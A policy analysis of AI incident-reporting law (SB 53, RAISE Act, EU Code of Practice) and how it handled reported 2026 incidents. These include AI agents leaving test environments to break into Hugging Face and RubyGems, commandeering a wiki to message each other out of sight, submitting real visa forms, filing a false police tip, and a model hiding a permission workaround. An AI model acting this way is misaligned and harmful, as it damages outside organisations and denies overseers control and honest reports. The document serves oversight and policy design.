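The strong version shows that the model has the ability, though it seldom succeeds. An attacker can make up for a low success rate by running many copies. With a 5% chance per attempt, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. Even at 1%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is 39%. Safety after release therefore depends heavily on the safeguards, which an outside firm defeated in nine days.

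The official could ask for the retest, warn the national cybersecurity agency, and check how well the company protects the weights. The official could not conclude that the model could break into a bank, because a simulated network that nobody defends is easier to attack than a bank's. Three successes are also too few to show how fast abilities are improving from one model to the next.

A company that writes a candid report looks more dangerous than one that writes a vague report, even when their models are identical. If officials respond to candid reports mainly by adding restrictions, they will soon receive vaguer ones. They would do better to return vague reports as incomplete.

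### Reports on automated AI research

Some groups now want companies to report how much of their AI research their own models are doing. A company whose models do most of its research might improve them much faster than regulators expect. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces this idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that a smarter-than-human machine would cause an "intelligence explosion". Some observers think current AI-assisted research is an early stage of such a feedback loop, while others think it is just people using ordinary tools. The companies hold most of the evidence that could settle the question.

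Companies have voluntarily released some information about their models' capabilities. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that AI models write 80% of Anthropic's code, and quotes the company's estimate that the length of the tasks its models can reliably complete alone doubles roughly every four months. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two leading developers released information about models helping to build their successors in one week of September 2026. Reports on this subject are still unusual enough that *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) called one from October a "rare look".

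Officials would also need more specific information than the 80% figure, because writing code is only part of research. The model's share of the code would be the same whether a person chose every experiment and checked every result or approved whatever the model suggested.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has produced the most developed proposal. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups complained to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. In October, ARI proposed that companies be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

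ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published two months earlier, had explained how such reports could work. Its proposal would cover companies that had started training a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report to the federal government every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. ARI based this schedule on the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which file quarterly accounts and prompt notices of major events.

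The main measure would be the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each of several categories of research. An auditor can check this against a company's records. Companies could supplement it with their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the models had saved.

The share of computing power could still mislead if a company reported only one overall figure. Suppose a company uses 100 units in one quarter, 30 of them for research that AI agents run alone. In the next quarter the agents use 36 units, but a large training run directed by people raises the total to 300. The agents' share falls from 30% to 12% even though they use a fifth more computing power. Reporting by category reduces the problem, and reporting the absolute amounts as well would nearly remove it.

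ARI also wants each filing to show whether people still control the research. Companies would have to state whether people can and do step in before anyone uses the AI's output, whether they have enough time and information to judge it, and whether the review process gives them real control. Companies would also have to support their answers with figures, such as the share of AI output that a person has examined.

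Such figures could help officials judge a company's oversight. If agents make 4,000 changes to a company's code in a week and ten people review them all, each reviewer handles 80 changes per working day, or one every six minutes. That pace would give an official good reason to doubt that the reviewers understood what they were approving. A company that properly reviewed a quarter of the changes might have better oversight than one that claimed to review them all.

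The hardest term to define is "material change". A company clearly makes one when it lets agents alter its training software without human approval. But automation may also increase by a few percentage points every month, with no obvious day for the four-day deadline to begin. ARI would leave such details to regulators, who would need to set numerical triggers. Otherwise, each company would decide for itself when a gradual change had become material.

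These reports would be confidential, with public summaries only for the category that covers safety, evaluation and oversight. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, favours publishing more. Its *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that companies share information about trends and risks publicly, and that Congress legislate for transparency about how they manage those risks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly recommends making information public unless it is particularly sensitive, in which case it would go only to the government. Outside scientists could then use the published information to do better work on safety and security.

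That argument is strongest for the figures on human review, from which competitors would learn little, and weaker for the figures on computing power, which could reveal a company's strategy.

Existing rules require little reporting on the use of AI to develop AI. Under the Code, a company must report whether it has used a model to develop others and whether it intends to use AI to improve the model over the next six months, but it does not have to provide measurements. In California, a company might mention automated research in its summary of internal-use risks if it considered the risk catastrophic. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote lists the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research among the challenges California still has to address.

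### Trade secrets and paperwork

Companies have good reason to object to some of these questions. The Code's examples of what a Model Report might contain include new findings about how to improve models with scale, and a summary of any new design that makes models much more efficient. These are some of the most valuable secrets in the industry, and a competitor that obtained them through a leak could save months of work.

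The EU has tried to limit the danger. Its officials have a legal duty to protect confidential information, and the report needs only a high-level description of the model's design. The company keeps the detailed version and supplies it if the AI Office asks. A break-in at the AI Office would therefore expose less information than one at the company.

Officials could narrow their questions further. They need to know that a new method cuts the compute needed for training to a fifth, because that affects which models a compute threshold covers, but they rarely need to know how the method works. They do need the details of a safeguard's weaknesses to judge the risk. A leak of those details would help attackers more than competitors, so governments should restrict who can read the report and store it securely.

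The paperwork objection also has some merit. The company in the example would produce a notice, two frameworks, a Model Report, a transparency report and quarterly summaries for three states. But these documents draw on much the same tests, which a careful developer would run anyway. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the British research institute GovAI, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and the Code lets a company supply a link to such a description.

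The Code also lets companies file a single report for several closely related models and refer to earlier filings, and it lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail. The concession to smaller companies is the most questionable of these, because a small company can build a dangerous model, and officials would then have less information about it. CSET expects companies that sign the Code to have less administrative work than those that prove their compliance in other ways.

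Duplication between American states is easier to fix. The three authorities could accept one summary on a common form, which would save companies some work and make their answers easier to compare. ARI's blueprint would let a federal filing satisfy a state requirement if it covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could still ask for more, so companies might still have to file some extra forms.

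## Reports of safety incidents

Developers can plan for the filings described so far, which are due on fixed dates or at known stages of a model's life, but an incident report is due only after something goes wrong. The law has to specify which events count, what the developer must know before the deadline starts to run, how long it then has to report, what the report must contain, and what obligations to officials follow. New York and Illinois copied California's list of events but set a shorter deadline. The EU's rules differ from the American ones on almost every point.

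### Which events count

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". In AGORA's text of the law, the term covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (removal) of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
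- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception by a model is the only one of these categories that a developer must report when no harm has occurred. Amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some of the categories to events that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

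The clause on catastrophic risk applies only to risks to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property, because SB 53 defines the term that way. A chemical attack carried out with a model's help would probably not count if it injured 30 people.

The exclusion for evaluations is reasonable because developers build tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and without it, the developers that looked hardest for deception would have the most incidents to report. But it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so a developer cannot rely on it if a model deceives its monitors during a test of its coding ability. The developer must then decide whether the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not specify how to measure that. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview worked around a permission limit and covered it up, Anthropic could have argued that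 one small act of concealment fell short of the standard.

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition does not mention the theft of a model.

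The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds serious cybersecurity breaches. In its glossary, exfiltration means that an unauthorised person, or the model itself, has gained access to the weights or moved them out of secure storage. Developers of frontier models have had little other official guidance on what counts as a serious incident. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance that September, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

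### When the report is due

| Rule | Event | The clock starts when the developer | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovers the incident | 15 days | Optional amendments |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same definition | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | Optional amendments |
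| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Same definition | Learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Optional amendments |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovers the danger | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | None specified |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
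| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Same | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death of a person | Same | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days | Same |

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul proposed giving developers 15 days to report safety incidents, as California does, and requiring reports only of incidents that had definitely taken place. Legislators insisted on a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report that begins when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes both, and the sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists them among the law's improvements on California's.

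A report's due date depends on when the countdown starts as well as how many days the law allows. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer sees strong evidence that an agent has escaped its control and changed a hospital patient's drug dose, injuring the patient. Investigators confirm this on 12 March. New York and Illinois require a report by 4 March. The EU requires one by 16 March, because its 15 days start once the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the agent caused the injury. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery but does not define discovery. If it means confirmation, California's report is not due until 27 March, more than three weeks after New York's.

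The EU gives developers two days to report a disrupted power grid and ten to report a death. The grid deadline is probably shorter because an infrastructure failure can spread while officials wait, whereas connecting a death to a model may take some investigation.

The states' 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Theft of weights and loss of control qualify only once somebody has been hurt. Read literally, the rule would not require a developer to warn anyone that thieves were about to use its stolen model to release a pathogen. The law should not rely on companies to call the police voluntarily, even though almost any company would.

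Every frontier developer must report safety incidents, but the fines apply only to large ones. Kodama and Chen quote the California penalty clause, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers. New York and Illinois also fine only large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million faces no fine under these clauses for failing to report.

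### What the developer writes

In California, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York and the text from the Illinois General Assembly require the same information, which a company could provide in half a page. Under the Illinois text, however, the report goes to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

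The EU Code calls for much more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the developer reports a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role in them, the corrective measures, a root cause analysis, and any patterns found while monitoring the model since release. In November 2025 the Commission published a form with fields for this information, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) records.

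No developer could complete all of that in two days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the first report contains what the developer knows and notes what is missing. The developer then supplies the missing information in updates every four weeks. An incident counts as resolved when the developer has repaired the harm, where possible, and has assessed and reduced the related risks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

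Under the state laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but does not have to. California officials could therefore learn that a model had hurt someone without ever learning why. In New York, the RAISE Act lets a new office consider rules that would require more information after an incident.

To learn of incidents involving their models, signatories of the EU Code must monitor the press, research papers and incident databases, and give customers and outsiders a way to report them. According to act legal, the Commission thinks companies have to keep records continuously, because evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and may be gone by the time they learn of it. The states instead let members of the public report incidents directly to officials. That helps, but it may not produce many reports. In a European Commission poll, consumers who had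 problems with a product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time.

### Seven choices, and how nine industries made them

That poll comes from Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the most thorough attempt so far to learn from older reporting systems. They studied nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They concluded that anyone designing a system has seven choices to make:

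- its goal, which may be to learn from accidents or to hold companies accountable for them
- who reports, and to whom
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights
- how far an event must have progressed, from a hazard, to exposure to the hazard, to a near miss, to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or taking action against it.

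The American and European AI laws both require developers to report, under their own names, to a government body that keeps the reports confidential. They differ most on which types of event developers must report and how far an event must have progressed before it has to be reported. The EU Code covers safety, security and rights together, which Wei and Heim found unusual. The American state laws cover safety incidents, but they cover security breaches only when the breach injures someone.

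Wei and Heim argue that the goals of learning and accountability conflict, because people who expect punishment stop voluntarily reporting their mistakes. Few of the reporting systems they studied try to do both. Where an industry wants both, they suggest that a regulator run one system for accountability and another agency run a separate one for learning.

This is persuasive, but the scheme covers only learning and accountability. Wei and Heim deliberately leave emergencies aside, so it omits warning, the purpose that California's legislators stressed most. They wrote in the findings of SB 53 that officials need prompt reports to respond to emerging risks to public safety. One form cannot serve both warning and learning well, because officials need a warning quickly, even if it is incomplete, but can wait for the accurate account that learning requires.

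#### Data breaches: a compulsory system

Every American state requires companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data, and many also require a report to the state's Attorney General. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that the requirement to notify the Attorney General reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The requirement may have worked partly by prevention, if companies protected data more carefully because they knew they would have to report any theft to an official.

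Kesari also found a loophole in some states' laws, which exempted the theft of encrypted data. The exemption is sensible when the key is safe, since encrypted files are useless without it, but companies also did not disclose thefts in which the intruder had taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Companies will rely on the exact wording of an exemption even where its purpose no longer applies. This could happen with California's rule that AI developers must report a theft of model weights only if it injures someone. The rule spares developers from reporting harmless breaches, but it also lets them stay silent about a theft that has not yet caused harm.

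Vague wording can also let companies dispute what they must report. When the US road safety regulator failed to make clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that a defect existed or that it had anything to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for the faults it had denied. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" gives AI developers at least as much room to dispute what they must report.

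#### Aviation: a voluntary, confidential system

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, another airline's crew had almost made the same mistake in the same place. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting reports of near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over them, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, study the reports for hazards and send out alerts. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who wrote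 it.

The system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting, and credit its success to NASA's independence, the protection for people who report, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early.

The FAA's aviation incident reporting scheme, which NASA runs, has proved hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, since they compete fiercely and already hesitate to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other schemes also depend on trade unions, which are rare in AI companies.

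NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Most people in the industry could identify the developer from an alert about an agent that had escaped from a very large training run, even with the name removed. A confidential AI reporting scheme would probably have to share detailed findings only with developers and governments, and publish only general lessons.

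A reporting scheme for individual employees might work better than one for companies, because an employee could stay anonymous among a large developer's thousands of staff. UK AISI would be well suited to run such a scheme in Britain because it has technical staff and no power to fine anyone.

### The case for reporting near misses

The Dulles crash is a simple example of why near-miss reporting is useful. The same mistake often happens several times without harm before it kills anyone, and the harmless cases provide most of the same information. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

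If one AI incident in 300 caused harm, and incidents were independent, there would be an even chance of more than 200 near misses before the first harmful one. A government that required reports only of actual harm would learn nothing from those near misses. The one-in-300 ratio comes from other fields and may be quite wrong for AI, but even if one incident in 20 caused harm, there would be an even chance of at least 13 near misses first.

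The argument is stronger for frontier AI than for medicine in one respect. Hospitals have enough serious accidents to learn from, but a catastrophe caused by AI may happen only once, so developers and governments need to learn before it happens.

Small mishaps do not always predict large ones. In April 2010, managers visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work, and the rig exploded that night. The injury count reflected slips and falls, not the danger of a blowout. Four months earlier, the rig's owner had narrowly avoided a similar blowout on another of its rigs, in the North Sea, but the lessons never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. This suggests that governments should ask for reports of near misses of the catastrophes they fear, and pay less attention to the total number of incidents.

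Current AI laws require little reporting of near misses. The state laws cover only one kind, deception by a model. The EU Code asks for data on near misses mainly after a related serious incident has happened, which is later than the data would have been most useful.

### Too many reports, or too few

Legislators had some reason to be cautious, because a low reporting threshold can overwhelm an agency with reports. If a developer's agents complete 10 million tasks a week and mislead their monitors, however trivially, in one of every 100,000, that is 100 events a week, or 5,200 a year. Six such developers would send about 31,000 reports a year, and at an hour each, reading them would occupy 17 officials full-time. Most reports would describe an agent that had claimed to run a test it had skipped, and officials could easily miss the serious ones among them.

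Officials can avoid this and still collect reports of near misses. The EU Code lets a developer combine similar serious incidents in the report on the first of them. A law could go further and let developers report most near misses in batches, perhaps with the quarterly summaries that large developers already send to California. It could require a prompt report only when one more failed safeguard would have led to serious harm. Developers would still dispute some cases, but this test is easier to apply than asking whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

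Duplicate requirements add to the work of reporting. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had created at least 45 reporting requirements by 2023, some of which overlapped, and the scattered reports were hard to combine. From January 2027, if a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured as a result, it may have to notify Cal OES, the New York office, two Illinois authorities and the AI Office, on at least three timetables. If an equivalent federal rule exists, the state laws let officials accept reports made under it instead.

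Speed and accuracy are easier to reconcile. A developer with 15 days to report can rule out false alarms and give officials a better account, but if a model is attacking hospitals, that will be too late to help. A 72-hour deadline gets officials the news sooner, but the developer will sometimes be wrong. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe incidents, with a brief notice soon after discovery and details later. The EU has adopted this approach. New York and Illinois require the quick notice but not the follow-up, and California requires neither, except when lives are in immediate danger.

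To report an incident quickly, engineers who are trying to contain it have to stop and brief lawyers, and an early guess about the cause may mislead officials. Both problems are manageable if the first notice can be a few sentences long and the law does not treat honest errors in it as false statements. SB 53 partly protects such errors, since its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

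### Stolen weights and no injuries

A hypothetical theft shows how much the rules differ. On Monday 1 March 2027, a large American developer that has signed the EU Code notices unusual traffic leaving one of its servers. On Wednesday its engineers confirm that an outsider has copied the complete weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that the thief has used the model.

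A company whose model weights are stolen has no duty to report the theft in California, New York or Illinois if it has not led to death or bodily injury, no catastrophic risk has materialised, and the model has not deceived anyone. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline therefore does not apply. The company must still follow what its published safety framework says about responding to security breaches, but it writes that framework itself.

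Under the EU Code, the developer has five days to report. If it recognised on Monday 1 March that a theft of the weights was reasonably likely, its report is due on Saturday 6 March. If it could not have known before Wednesday 3 March, it has until 8 March. If it reports on 8 March, updates are due by 5 April and 3 May. It cannot get the weights back, so resolving the incident means closing the breach and dealing with the risk that the thieves will misuse the model. If it does both by 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July.

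A company that had not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that it owes the EU no report either. The AI Act requires all developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but only the Code lists the theft of weights as a serious incident. India's six-hour deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents could apply if the stolen copy had been on a server there.

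Small changes to the facts change the answers.

| What happens | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals the weights and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| The model deceives its monitors and copies its own weights to an outside server | 15 days, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition | 5 days |
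| The model tries to copy dummy weights in a test designed to elicit such deception | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| The thieves use the stolen model to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient dies | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for the disruption, 10 for the death |

The states may therefore require a report when a model removes its own weights, but not when a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service steals them, although the gang may be more likely to misuse them. In the hospital case, the thieves would run the model on their own computers, so the developer would have no logs of the attack. It might never learn that its model was responsible, yet the states' duty to report a theft depends on that fact.

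Earlier bills avoided this problem. California's SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would both have required developers to report stolen weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. Restoring that wording would add very few reports, because thefts of a frontier model's complete weights should be rare. Officials would learn of each theft in time to warn possible targets, such as hospitals and laboratories.

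## How the reporting rules worked in the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly left the environments where developers were training or testing them and acted on other organisations' systems. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the most serious case, but no American AI law required any of these incidents to be reported. Outside researchers revealed two of them.

### Who found out, and when

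In the best-known case, two OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Ashley Casovan of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, called it the first major fully autonomous cyberattack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google made a similar disclosure about a Gemini model on 18 September.

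Two earlier OpenAI incidents became public only in September. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. OpenAI's leaders knew of this weeks before the company confirmed it, according to a Reuters investigation cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In May, OpenAI agents also got into RubyGems, a public software registry. The registry suspended new registrations for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI maintained that its agents had used the site only for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

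Anthropic disclosed two stranger cases in October, both described by Hoefer. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application, but it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

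| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | What officials learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, on a date the Commission would not give |
| OpenAI agents on RubyGems | May | Outside researchers, on 11 September | The AI Office knew of it by mid-September but had no formal report |
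| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems | July | OpenAI, in July | OpenAI notified the AI Office |
| Claude models in three companies' systems | By early August | Anthropic, days after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily |
| Visa applications by an Anthropic model | May and August | Anthropic, in October | Anthropic told the US government |
| False police tip by an Anthropic model | July | Anthropic, in October | Anthropic told the police in early October |

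The police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report the tip. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic found it in late September. A reporting deadline would have made little difference, because it would have started only when Anthropic knew about the tip. By contrast, OpenAI's leaders already knew about the wiki, so a deadline of 15 days, or even a month, could have led to an earlier report if the law had covered the event.

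### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face breach

California officials concluded that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising, because three of the law's four types of critical safety incident require harm that did not occur. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, but the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt.

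SB 53 also requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk includes models that evade control or carry out cyberattacks by themselves, which is close to what these models did. But the breach of one technology company came nowhere near the casualties or damage that the definition requires.

The remaining category is deception by a model, which a developer must report even if nobody is hurt, provided that it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not have helped OpenAI, because it was testing the models' cyber abilities. Officials could still have found that the law did not apply, either because a model can leave a test environment without deceiving anybody or because the law gives no measure of a material increase in risk. The second reason seems weak to a layman, since a model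 breaking out of a test and attacking a real company is fairly direct evidence that its developer's controls can fail.

If the same models had entered a hospital's network and a patient had been injured as a result, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report, even though its failure of control would have been the same. SB 53 therefore made the duty to report depend on which organisation the models reached, which OpenAI could not control once they were loose.

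The law missed the breach, but not because the models were still inside the company. SB 53 requires an incident report to state whether the event involved internal use, so legislators clearly expected some incidents before release.

### The other American rules

New York's RAISE Act was not in force in July, and it would not have helped if it had been, because New York copied California's definition. Illinois copied it too, so an identical breach in January 2027 could still go unreported in all three states.

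*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that older American laws also require companies to disclose some incidents. Securities and Exchange Commission rules give a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material to investors. OpenAI was not a public company in July. The rule also mainly covers damage to a company's own systems and data, so an attack by the company's AI agents on somebody else might not count, even for a listed developer such as Google's parent, Alphabet.

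State data-breach laws would normally require the company whose data the agents had reached to notify people, but only if the data included certain kinds of personal information. That company might be able to describe what was taken without knowing why a model took it. The Federal Trade Commission can act after the fact against a developer that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards, but that power does not provide officials with a report.

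Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in a test unless the behaviour causes a data breach, investor losses, consumer harm or an event covered by an industry's own rules. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wanted legislators to expand these laws because he thought voluntary disclosure had its limits.

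### Attempts to strengthen SB 53

Senator Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in rejecting the first, SB 1047. He has a good case, because the bill would have required developers to report as a safety incident any model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, or any critical failure of their technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had increased, but the absence of injuries would not have exempted it from reporting.

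On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. The company proposed that the law cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

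OpenAI's definition would be an improvement because it requires no injury, and the word "could" would bring in some near misses. It would probably cover the Hugging Face breach and the Claude models' entry into three companies' systems. It is less clear that it would cover the visa applications, the police tip, or the wiki, where the agents took over a website but are not known to have obtained anything confidential. OpenAI's proposed rule therefore fitted its most public failure much better than its less public ones. A broader rule would cover any significant action that a developer's agents take on an outside system without instructions.

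The request came ten days before the legislature's last day to pass bills that year. The governor's deadline for signing bills was 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November, the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote still listed getting sufficient information on serious incidents as something California needed to do. It described SB 53 as a first step that should generate evidence for later laws.

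On 7 December, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to revise and rename SB 53. In *RTFB*, a sympathetic reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, strengthen enforcement and place outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also revise the provisions on critical safety incidents and treat AI that automates AI research as a catastrophic risk. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of the bill, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor. Mowshowitz expects it to pass in similar form once legislators have fixed some technical problems.

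The evaluators could matter as much as any new definition, because somebody with access to a developer's records might notice an incident that the company missed or decided not to report. A second bill introduced the same day, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, goes much further. It would require monthly reports and limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research, so it is likely to meet much more resistance.

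### What OpenAI reported to the EU

The EU's rules worked better for the Hugging Face breach, in that the company responsible sent officials a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. OpenAI has signed the whole Code of Practice, which includes a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

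The Act's requirements for the other two OpenAI incidents are less clear. The Next Web reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki incident, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, lists it among the incidents OpenAI had not reported. Regnier's confirmation is the stronger evidence, but he did not say when the report arrived. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", so a report filed in September about events in the spring might have complied or been a serious breach, depending on when OpenAI understood what had happened.

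According to both accounts, the rules were hard to apply. Nobody had shown that the wiki agents stole anything or did measurable harm, so neither that deadline nor the longer one for serious harm clearly applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident but regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that a model had acted in ways its developer did not intend. How a company classified an event could therefore affect whether officials heard about it at all.

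The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading the phrase "serious incident" narrowly. OpenAI may instead have thought its agents had done little harm, since it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI knew about the earlier episodes and considered them near misses, then under the Code's rule on near misses it should have described them in its report on Hugging Face.

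On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Euronews (2026). Eleven days later OpenAI published an internal framework meant to speed up such reports, and disclosed several more cases. The framework may well lead to more disclosure, but OpenAI can change it or decide how to interpret it, and it does not bind other developers.

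### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied voluntarily to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to the Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests under the new powers had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot leave, as well as outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. On 9 October the Commission convened the Act's independent scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

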